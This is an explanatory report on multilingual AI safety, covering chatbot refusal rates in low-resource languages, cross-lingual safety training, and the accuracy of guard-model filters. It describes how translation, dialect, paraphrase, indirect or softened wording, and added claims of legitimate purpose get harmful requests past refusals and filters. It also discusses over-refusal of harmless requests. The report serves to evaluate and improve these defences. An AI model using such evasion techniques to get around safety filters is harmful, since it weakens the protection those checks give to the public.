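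The repair also worked on harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian, Javanese and related languages, so its success does not depend on Google Translate's wording. Refusals of these requests rose by 44 to 74 points, depending on the model. The classifiers had most trouble with privacy, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, where the wording is less direct than in many weapons requests. An explicit request for help making a weapon may be one of the easier cases. A question about a legal gun from someone who made a threat three messages earlier would probably be harder, because the question itself sounds innocent.

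The researchers tested only small open models, and the repair requires access to a model's activations. It also offers no guarantee against deliberate jailbreaks.

### Safe answers that nobody can use

A low-resource language can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. By their measure, the model refused all of them, although it had refused only 29% of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages Aziz and colleagues tested.

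The definition of a refusal probably explains much of this difference. The judge in the Hausa study counted an answer as a refusal if it contained nothing harmful, even if it was gibberish. The judge rated 96.2% of the model's answers as low quality. When a user asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), the model replied in Chinese. Such a model gives little weapons advice in Hausa because it can barely write the language, and this protection will disappear as its Hausa improves.

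The researchers then tried to teach the model to refuse properly. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and then direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. The quality score in the last column gives full marks for fluent, appropriate Hausa and half marks for awkward but understandable Hausa.

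| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Quality of answers to harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuning, all examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Both methods, corrected examples | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Both methods, all examples | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

All five versions had a perfect refusal rate, so that rate could not distinguish them. Fine-tuning taught the model to decline in readable Hausa, but the model also declined many harmless requests. Preference training reduced those mistakes but ruined the Hausa again, because it rewards a model for preferring one answer to another, not for writing well.

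The extra machine-translated examples helped fine-tuning despite their errors. They did little for preference training, because both answers in each pair were safe and the model had little to learn from comparing them. The study used one small model and an automated judge, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful. However, the loss of quality after preference training is too large to dismiss.

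### Training refusals that carry over to other languages

Writing good and bad answers for every language is expensive, and few languages have enough people doing it. Lemofouet and colleagues' review attributes the gap between languages to uneven training text, a shortage of preference data from native speakers, poor transfer of safety training between languages, and tests that don't account for local culture. It groups the remedies into better data, new training objectives, and direct changes inside the model. Careful selection can reduce the number of examples needed. In one Hindi project, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

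Two methods from 2026 try to extend refusals to languages for which the developers have no safety examples at all.

#### Learning from the model's own English answers

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The student copy receives a harmful question in a language such as Bengali. The teacher copy receives the same question, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The method needs translated questions but no sample answers.

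Some tokens matter more than others, as Qi and colleagues found when they traced refusals to the first few words. Qin and colleagues therefore weight each token by

*w* = *c* × (1 − *p*),

where *c* measures how confident the teacher is, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives that token only a 10% chance, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The training thus concentrates on places where the teacher is sure and the student disagrees.

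The English question and the instruction to reason both helped. In one version of the method, Llama-3-8B's failure rate across ten languages was 2.0% with both, 7.0% with only the English question and 8.0% with only the instruction. Giving the teacher ready-made refusals instead produced a failure rate of 11.6% and cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 48% to 19%, apparently because the student learned a shortcut.

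#### Attaching refusals to meaning

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that activations in a model's early and late layers cluster by language, so an English question lies near other English questions. In the middle layers they cluster by meaning, so the same question in English and Swahili has nearly the same activations. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that models still carry information about harm in languages where they fail to refuse.

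The researchers picked the layer where clustering by meaning exceeded clustering by language by the widest margin. They trained a small classifier there to recognise harmful requests, then trained the model to write its answers with the classifier's output as an extra signal. The choice of layer mattered. With the classifier at Llama-3.1-8B's last layer instead, the average failure rate was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from the best ordinary training method.

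A model's ability to recognise harmful requests still depended on how well it knew the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general test scores in Swahili, then levelled off. A model that barely understands a language may therefore miss the harm in a request, while a more competent one is more likely to recognise the harm but fail to refuse.

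#### Results in Swahili

Both teams used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful questions in ten languages, and neither trained on Swahili safety examples. The table gives the share of answers that failed the test. The self-distillation figures are for the version that trains on answers written by the teacher copy.

| Model and method | Swahili, before | Swahili, after | Ten languages, before | Ten languages, after |
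|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 69.5% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 94.9% | 63.8% | 21.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LASA | 46.0% | 8.0% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LASA | 56.0% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Qin and colleagues count both unsafe and invalid answers as failures. Invalid answers made up 57.1 points of Qwen3-8B's 63.8% failure rate, and unsafe ones only 6.7. The model had mostly reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a valid answer in Swahili. Yang and colleagues follow the same earlier scoring procedure, so their rates may also include some invalid answers.

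LASA's advantage was smaller on a second set of questions. There it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate in Bengali from 65% to 17%, but two ordinary training methods lowered it to 15%. LASA also did less well when the model had to infer the harm from the request. Yang and colleagues left out requests that could be harmful or harmless depending on the answer, and those include many questions about guns.

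Self-distillation can teach only what the teacher copy already does, so a model that answers a weapons question in English will not learn to refuse it in Swahili. Training on a stronger model's refusals can also make jailbreaks more successful. Lemofouet and colleagues review a project where this raised the success of jailbreaks against open models by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the effect. They also cite evidence that teaching a model a new language from harmless text can weaken its existing refusals, so developers who add a language need to retest refusals in the languages the model already handled.

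### Commercial chatbots

Larger commercial models write better in low-resource languages than the small open ones do, which should help them recognise harm but also makes any harmful answer more usable. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with requests about violence and poisons. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

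This is weak evidence for a language gap, because the wording changed along with the language. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages had a cultural or historical setting. The scoring also relied mainly on English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. With only 14 requests per language, the margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 26 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the four African languages could easily be due to chance. The drop from English is too large to be due to chance alone, but some of it may come from the wording or the scoring.

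Anthropic's tests suggest a much smaller gap between widely used languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the April 2026 model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across seven languages. None of the seven is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' definition, so the result is not evidence about Khmer or Yoruba.

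An overall score can also hide one weak language. If a model responded safely 98% of the time in six languages and 75% of the time in a seventh, its average would be 94.7%. Anthropic reported about the same average for Mythos 5.1 across seven languages before adding its chatbot's system instructions. The company also says that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, which is a reason to publish each language's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

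## Can one filter cover a hundred languages?

If a chatbot refuses less often in Khmer or Yoruba, a separate filter that works in those languages could still block its harmful answers. Some guard models now accept text in a hundred languages or more, but their developers have tested them in far fewer, mostly on text translated from English.

Developers have tried four designs: translating every message into English and filtering the translation, training a filter on a few languages in the hope that it also works in others, training it on dozens of languages at once, and building a separate filter for each language. Most published multilingual scores combine many kinds of harm, so they measure how well a filter handles other languages in general rather than how much weapons advice it catches.

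### How high accuracy can hide missed harm

Suppose that 1,000 messages reach a filter and 100 of them are harmful. The filter flags 30 of the harmful ones and nothing else. It has labelled those 30 and all 900 harmless messages correctly, so its accuracy is

(30 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 93%.

The filter's precision is 100%, because every message it flags is harmful. But its recall is only 30%, because it misses 70 of the 100 harmful messages. A filter that never flagged anything would have 90% accuracy.

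Real filters can perform much like this. *SingGuard* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Ant Group on its guard model, also tests other companies' filters. On chatbot answers in 17 languages, Google's ShieldGemma-9B had 88% accuracy, 95% precision and 32% recall. Those figures imply that about 18% of the answers were harmful, so a filter that flagged nothing would have had 82% accuracy.

Most papers report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

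F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

The filter in the example has an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 46%, which shows the problem that accuracy hides. But F1 is misleading when a test contains only harmful messages, because false alarms are then impossible and a filter that flags everything gets 100%.

### Translating first and filtering in English

A developer who already has a good English filter can use it on other languages by translating the text into English first. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested this approach on toxic language such as insults and hate speech, using texts that people had written and labelled in 17 languages. The researchers compared the best combination of translator and English filter with the best filter that read the original text.

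Translation outperformed the other filter in 13 of 16 languages when that filter was trained on a different kind of text, but in only 3 of 7 when it was trained on the same kind of text in the same language. Translation also helped less in languages with little web text or poor translation systems, where help is most needed.

Translation errors carry over to the filter. Suppose an English filter catches 95% of harmful messages that reach it with their meaning intact, and none of the others. If translation preserves the meaning only 70% of the time, the system catches 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, of harmful messages.

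*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, distinguishes toxicity that a translator adds from toxicity that it deletes. The paper concentrates on added toxicity because users mind it more. For a filter that checks translated requests, deletion is worse, because the filter checks a harmless version while the chatbot receives the original message.

Some translators are language models trained to refuse harmful requests, so they may decline to translate a harmful message. The Meta researchers reduced such refusals by training Llama 3.1 specifically for translation, but this could make toxicity harder to detect in low-resource languages. An application could instead treat each refusal as a warning sign, though it would also flag harmless messages that the translator declined.

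These results may not carry over to weapons advice, because insulting someone is different from asking for help to hurt them. For example, a polite question about which gun to use on someone contains no insult. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves a well-known toxicity test out of its evaluation because of this difference.

### Training on a few languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a filter on 13 languages and designed it to cover 100. They started from XLM-R, a model that had already learned from ordinary text in 100 languages, and chose the training languages in four steps:

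1. They translated the same set of harmful questions into all 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged its activations, which gave one point per language.
3. They grouped nearby points into eight clusters. Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala fell into one, for example, and Swahili, Hausa and Amharic into another.
4. They picked one or two languages from each cluster, mostly ones with plenty of text, and trained the filter on about 30,000 labelled English examples and their machine translations.

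The larger version has about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Across six test sets, its average F1 was 86.3% in English. In 11 languages it had not trained on, the average ranged from 82.6% in Icelandic to 86.3% in Javanese.

Four of the six test sets behind this apparently near-perfect transfer contain only harmful messages, so they can't show whether the filter also flags harmless ones. On JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, F1 fell from 78.1% in English to 71.5% in Hausa and 68.6% in Thai. A filter that flagged every request would score 66.7%, slightly below the Thai result and above the 62.4% that the smaller version of CREST scored in Thai.

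The same problem affects an experiment on which training languages help most. A version trained on Hindi alone averaged an F1 of 86.3% across six Indic languages, and adding Chinese raised it to 87.6%. But the score rose on all four harmful-only sets and fell on both sets that include harmless messages. The pattern was the same in six East and Southeast Asian languages when Bansal and Mishra added Hindi to Chinese. A filter that had only become quicker to flag messages would produce this pattern too.

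Machine translation may flatter the scores as well, since the developers used it for both the training examples and the tests. On a naturally collected set of harmful questions tied to particular cultures, the larger version's F1 was only 56.8%. Because that set is entirely harmful, precision is 100% and the formula gives the recall:

R = F1 ÷ (2 − F1) = 0.568 ÷ 1.432 ≈ 40%.

The filter missed about 60% of the questions.

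Khmer is one of the 100 languages, but not one of the 11 for which Bansal and Mishra give separate low-resource results. Yoruba does not appear in their published clusters. *Omnilingual MT* claims broader coverage for OmniTOX, a toxicity filter for 1,600 languages. Averaged over 30 languages, a version trained only on English and Spanish scored a toxic text higher than a harmless one about 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but more than 1,500 of the languages have no result.

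### Training on many languages at once

Other developers train their filters on far more languages. PolyGuard, from an academic team, supports 17, HaloGuard was trained on 46, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119. The table gives their F1 scores for judging requests from PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 requests and answers in 17 languages.

| Filter | Languages supported | Parameters | F1 on requests |
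|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PolyGuard Smol | 17 | 0.5 billion | 83.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 17 | 7 billion | 87.1% |
| HaloGuard, small | 46 | 0.8 billion | 86.1% |
| HaloGuard, large | 46 | 4 billion | 88.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 119 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 119 | 8 billion | 87.8% |

Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and its strict setting counts controversial text as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's figures come from *SingGuard* and the others from *HaloGuard 1.0*, so differences of a point or so may reflect how each paper ran the test. The test also includes none of the six low-resource languages in which Aziz and colleagues measured refusals, so these scores do not show how the filters perform in Khmer or Yoruba.

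Training data is harder to produce for languages with fewer resources. HaloGuard's developers used language models to translate their examples. One model got stuck repeating itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. Another model, which checked that translations kept their harmful meaning, rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The developers then switched off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on simpler checks for refusals and repetition.

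### When a filter treats a language as a threat

An early version of HaloGuard learned to associate non-Latin writing with danger because its developers had translated only the harmful examples. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. If every Chinese message in the training data is harmful, a filter can label them all correctly by recognising the script, without learning what they mean.

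The developers then translated each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same subject, so that the script no longer indicated the label. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. The table gives the error rates of the smaller HaloGuard model.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
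| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

With the Indic rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, the filter would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 6,800 others. Its precision would be 1.4%, so a company could hardly use the filter at that setting.

The rows for Indic and Southeast Asian languages may each represent a single language. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives an overall false positive rate of 23.9%. The group rates produce that figure if the test used the languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which has ten European languages, three East Asian ones, and one each of English, Arabic, Hindi and Thai:

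(10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.1 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) ÷ 17 ≈ 23.9.

The averages for F1 and for the larger model match in the same way. The developers are reassured by the 86.1% score on what they describe as two separate multilingual tests, but the arithmetic suggests that these were the same test.

They also compare the error rates with a false positive rate of 4.3% in English, averaged over seven test sets. The 22.1% in the table is probably a fairer comparison. By that standard, the filter treats Chinese and Arabic much like English, and the severe bias is limited to Hindi and Thai.

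It is unclear why the filter does worse in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the data for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones. But the share was even lower for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), and the filter did much better in both groups. Using a larger model does little to solve the problem, since it still flagged 60.7% of harmless requests in the Indic group.

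### Requests and answers transfer differently

A filter that judges requests well in many languages may judge answers badly, or the reverse. *SingGuard* tested both tasks and found that performance carries over to other languages differently for each. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translations of an English set called WildGuardMix, so comparing a filter's scores on the two sets gives a rough idea of how much worse it does when the language changes. The table shows F1 scores.

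| Filter | Requests, English | Requests, 17 languages | Answers, English | Answers, 17 languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SingGuard-8B | 88.8% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 89.0% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.7% | 72.3% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| WildGuard | 88.7% | 76.9% | 51.9% | 50.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.3% | 49.8% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

All five filters did worse on requests in the multilingual set. SingGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were trained on many languages, lost about a point, while WildGuard, which was trained on English, lost 12 points. Three of the five did slightly better on answers in the multilingual set. This may be because a harmful answer states the harmful content, while a filter may have to infer the purpose of a short request from its phrasing.

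When filters misjudge requests, they usually do so by missing harmful ones. On the multilingual set, Llama Guard 3 had 96% precision but caught only 58% of harmful requests. WildGuard also had 96% precision and caught 64%. When WildGuard judged answers, it still caught about 65% of harmful ones, but its precision fell to 41%, so more than half of the answers it flagged were harmless. A developer who tested WildGuard only on requests would expect very few false alarms but get many when using it on answers.

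A filter can also catch a larger share of harmful answers than of harmful requests. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic language, the loose setting of Qwen3Guard caught 85% of harmful answers but 35% of harmful requests. ShieldGemma's F1 on requests was only about 60% in English, so language is not the main reason for its low recall.

### A filter for one language

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) built a filter for Polish alone. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts from chatbot requests and social media, with seven or eight ratings per text. They trained the filter to predict the share of raters who would put a text in each category, so texts the volunteers disagreed on counted as borderline.

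The researchers then ran several filters on 3,000 randomly chosen requests from Polish chatbot users. People checked each flagged request against the definition of harm used by the filter that flagged it. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Filter | Messages flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
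| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each flagged 66 messages correctly, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms. They may not have caught the same 66 messages, because they define harm differently. Bielik Guard, for instance, counts vulgar language as harmful. Nobody checked the messages that all the filters let through, so the test cannot measure recall, the share of harmful messages that each filter caught.

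Specialising in Polish does not explain the whole advantage. HerBERT-PL-Guard is also a Polish filter of the same size, but it was trained partly on translated examples, and most of its flags were wrong. The researchers credit their authentic Polish data and narrower set of categories, though they say they cannot separate the two effects.

Bielik Guard has no weapons category. Its closest category is crime, which covers instructions for offences such as drug production and fraud. Its F1 score for crime was about 71%, compared with 89% for self-harm. An early version was too sensitive to crime, so the researchers changed the threshold. Precision on requests from ordinary users then rose from 67% to 78%, but recall on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%.

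This design is also hard to repeat. The Polish project needed more than 60,000 individual ratings, so the same effort in 100 languages would take over six million. Many languages lack a comparable community of volunteers or have too few real chatbot conversations to rate.

### Dialect, slang and local names for weapons

People rarely write to chatbots in the standard language used in translated tests. They use dialect and slang, leave out accent marks, and switch languages mid-sentence. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that dialect and mixed-language text is especially likely to lose its meaning in translation. Irregular writing also weakens filters that read the original text. When Wróbel and colleagues altered the spelling, capitals and spacing of their Polish test messages, the smaller model's recall fell from 81%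 to 62%.

Translating training data can remove this variety. HaloGuard's developers found that language models tend to turn slang and terse messages into polished prose when they translate, and reduced this by having the translator describe each message's tone first. But no translated example mixes languages, and the Hindi ones use only the Devanagari script, although many people type Hindi in Latin letters. The developers acknowledge that mixed-language requests are only partly covered.

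Some filters handle mixed languages much better than others. On a set of harmful requests that combine several languages, the larger version of CREST had an F1 of 92%, while DuoGuard, another filter of about the same size, had 53%. Since the set contains only harmful requests, those scores correspond to recall of 86% and 36%. They don't measure how often either filter would flag a harmless message from someone who habitually mixes two languages.

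Local names for weapons could cause errors in all four designs. A translator may render a nickname literally, as the name of a harmless object. A filter trained on translated English examples learns the translator's words, which may not be the ones people use. Even a filter built from local examples can miss a name that is new or used in only one region. A filter may also block harmless answers, because the word for a weapon may also mean a farm tool or a kitchen knife.

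A machine-translated test is unlikely to reveal these errors, since it contains the translator's vocabulary too. Such tests are common because good alternatives are scarce. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, gives that reason for machine-translating its English tests into eight languages. For *BabelSafe* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead had language models write test messages directly in each target language, using local regulations and cultural settings. Native speakers agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. The test covers 12 languages, with separate versions for French in France and in Canada, but none of the six low-resource languages in which Aziz and colleagues found the weakest refusals.

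## Why does rewording a request change the verdict?

A filter can give different verdicts on two requests that are in the same language and mean the same thing. A guard model learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and its training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels. Some of those patterns are words, grammatical forms and formats that happened to appear more often in the unsafe examples. Rewording can remove them from a harmful request or add them to a harmless one.

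### How a word becomes a warning sign

Suppose half of a filter's training examples are harmful, and the word "rifle" appears in 40% of the harmful ones but only 1% of the harmless ones. The chance that an example containing the word is harmful is then

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.01) ≈ 98%.

A filter could classify nearly all of these examples correctly from that one word, without learning anything about intent. In use, it would wrongly flag a hunter who asks how to clean a rifle and miss someone who wants help with an attack but doesn't name a weapon. Real guard models combine many clues, but training can lead them to a similar shortcut.

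*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on the safety training of models that reason before answering, argues that sensitive words and familiar formats are much simpler to learn than intent. This suggests why models learn those shortcuts first. Once a model gets most training examples right from those cues, it has few errors left from which to learn anything subtler.

Grammar can also act as a cue for refusal. In *Mood Matters* (2026), harmful requests had the highest refusal rates when phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). Among harmless requests, commands (25%) and statements (30%) also had the highest rates.

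*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families and found that answer filters can also learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, which makes some text look safer than it is. Developers often collect sample answers from models trained to refuse, so refusal phrases tend to appear alongside the "safe" label. Two guard models trained on a different dataset, or on material derived from it, relied on this cue much less.

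### How often a paraphrase changes the label

Some verdicts change even when the text stays the same. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that general language models acting as safety judges changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their verdicts when given identical cases again. Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict every time on one set of cases. A study of paraphrase therefore has to measure how often verdicts change on identical text before it can attribute a change to the wording.

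Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrased chatbot replies. They used a small language model to write replies to prompts from a hate-speech dataset, reword the replies, and discard rewordings that changed the meaning. They then counted how many original replies had at least one paraphrase that the guard model gave the opposite label. This happened for less than 1% of the replies a guard model had confidently labeled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labeled unsafe, depending on the guard model.

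The second range looks alarming, but it overstates how often a single paraphrase works. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, ten paraphrases would give at least one change for

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of replies. The unsafe groups may also have been small, since one of the published rates, 35.71%, is what 5 changes in 14 replies would produce.

Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted met the researchers' standard for equivalence. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but found few of the true paraphrases. In one published example, a formal sentence about people returning to their national jurisdictions became a demand that they go back to their own country. It is reasonable for a filter to score those two sentences differently. The difference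 is harder to justify for another pair, in which "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided changing the meaning of replies by leaving each one intact and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. They gave 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, to eight automatic judges. Adding text that claimed a legitimate purpose made Llama Guard 4 change 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Nearly all of these errors recurred in three repeated tests, so chance does not explain them. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model, no added text changed more than 1.2% of verdicts, which is below the model's own noise of 1.5%.

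The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the model. After one kind of added text, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts under one set of instructions and 1.7% under a shorter set that told it to ignore tone and grade only the usable harmful content.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found much less sensitivity to English wording. They tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, against the user's request and the steps so far. They reworded 58 requests in six ways and left everything else unchanged. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a change in spacing did. The effect was larger for two purpose-built guards, at 1.8 and 3.5 points. Translation had a larger effect than rewording.

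These guards could judge the agent's actions as well as the user's request. When the researchers withheld the request, the best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts on all the original cases, because the actions were enough evidence. A filter's verdict depends far more on the user's phrasing when it has only one short message to judge.

Chatbots' own refusals also vary with wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original form but an unsafe one in at least one other. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and when a single form had a clear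 effect, it usually made responses safer. In a similar test of 250 harmless prompts, 6% to 18% got an answer in the original form but a refusal in another.

### Blunt and indirect versions of the same request

Ordinary paraphrases tend to be about as explicit as the original request. Karne (2026) deliberately varied explicitness in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

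Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real users. The last column below is based on 344 requests that the chatbot model Gemma-4-31B refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. It shows how many of these requests the filter let through in a version that Gemma answered.

| Filter | Indirect, flagged | Direct, flagged | Blunt, flagged | Let through, of 344 |
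|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. An indirect request might be milder and deserve an answer, so Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with the original request. Both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of the 344 requests.

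Indirect wording does not always help an attacker. In the five-model study by Zhou, Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.9% to 6.8% when the requests became indirect questions. The two studies used different models and rewrote the requests differently, so the increase Karne found is not a general rate for indirect language.

A filter adds the most protection when it catches the requests the chatbot would answer. Qwen3Guard missed 60% of the indirect requests, and Gemma answered 52.6%. If the two failed independently, about 32% of the indirect requests (0.526 × 0.60) would get past both. The actual share was about 39% (0.526 × 0.74) because the two tended to fail on the same requests, with Qwen3Guard missing 74% of those Gemma answered. Probes on Gemma's activations had the same weakness, because the model's internal signal of harm also dropped when the wording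 softened.

To test whether bluntness itself affects the verdict, Karne calculated the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests. He then added that change to the activations for other indirect requests without altering their text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. A change calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is strong evidence that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm, though Karne ran the experiment on only one guard model.

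### Training on harmless lookalikes

In the rifle example, developers could weaken the shortcut by adding harmless messages about rifles. Once the word appears in 40% of the harmless examples too, the chance that a message containing it is harmful falls to 50%, so the filter needs other evidence.

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies this idea with the paired requests mentioned earlier, which share vocabulary but differ in intent. For each narrow subcategory of harm, its developers wrote a harmless counterpart with one of nine kinds of purpose: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and the history of words. Each counterpart lists four to six real laws, cases, agencies or events and includes an instruction for the model that generates the examples to omit operational detail.

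The process produced about 156,000 harmless twins. The developers kept each twin in the same part of the data as its harmful partner. Otherwise a filter could be trained on one and tested on the other, and recognising the topic might be mistaken for recognising intent. They also used the same framings, such as role play or a claim of authority, for both harmful and harmless requests so that the framing would not predict the label.

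Twins address harmless requests that resemble a particular harm, such as a question about gun law. A filter can also flag everyday messages that don't resemble any harm, perhaps because of an angry tone or odd formatting. To address these errors, the developers added a broad set of harmless requests about subjects such as schoolwork, programming and creative writing. In the final data, 35% of examples are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are from the broad harmless set.

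Across seven English test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival. It missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers reviewed a large sample of the errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless requests that the test had mislabelled as harmful. But 97% of the false alarms they reviewed were real errors, so the model still has trouble with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

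The main results include no version of HaloGuard trained without the twins, so they do not show how much the twins helped. The nine angles also leave out many ordinary reasons to ask about a gun, such as hunting, sport and self-defence, so a filter may learn to allow a historian's question about rifles and still flag a hunter's.

To separate the effects of different training examples, Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested them on others. The first column of figures covers 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The last column covers harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

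| Training examples | Indirect harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with an alarming word flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings each | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
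| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing earlier scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests, original wording, plus 1,350 unmatched lookalikes | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Each trained version except the last also learned from either ordinary harmless messages or harmless rewrites. The last learned from both ordinary messages and lookalikes. When only harmful examples used indirect wording, the guard model learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples in the same three wordings removed most of the resulting false alarms and kept most of the gain.

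The last row shows that lookalikes can backfire. Karne took them from a test of over-refusal, whose requests are often indirect and close to a harmful subject. Because the lookalikes were all labelled safe, the guard model learned to treat indirect wording as harmless and missed nearly every indirect harmful request. Developers therefore have to match lookalikes to harmful examples in style as well as vocabulary.

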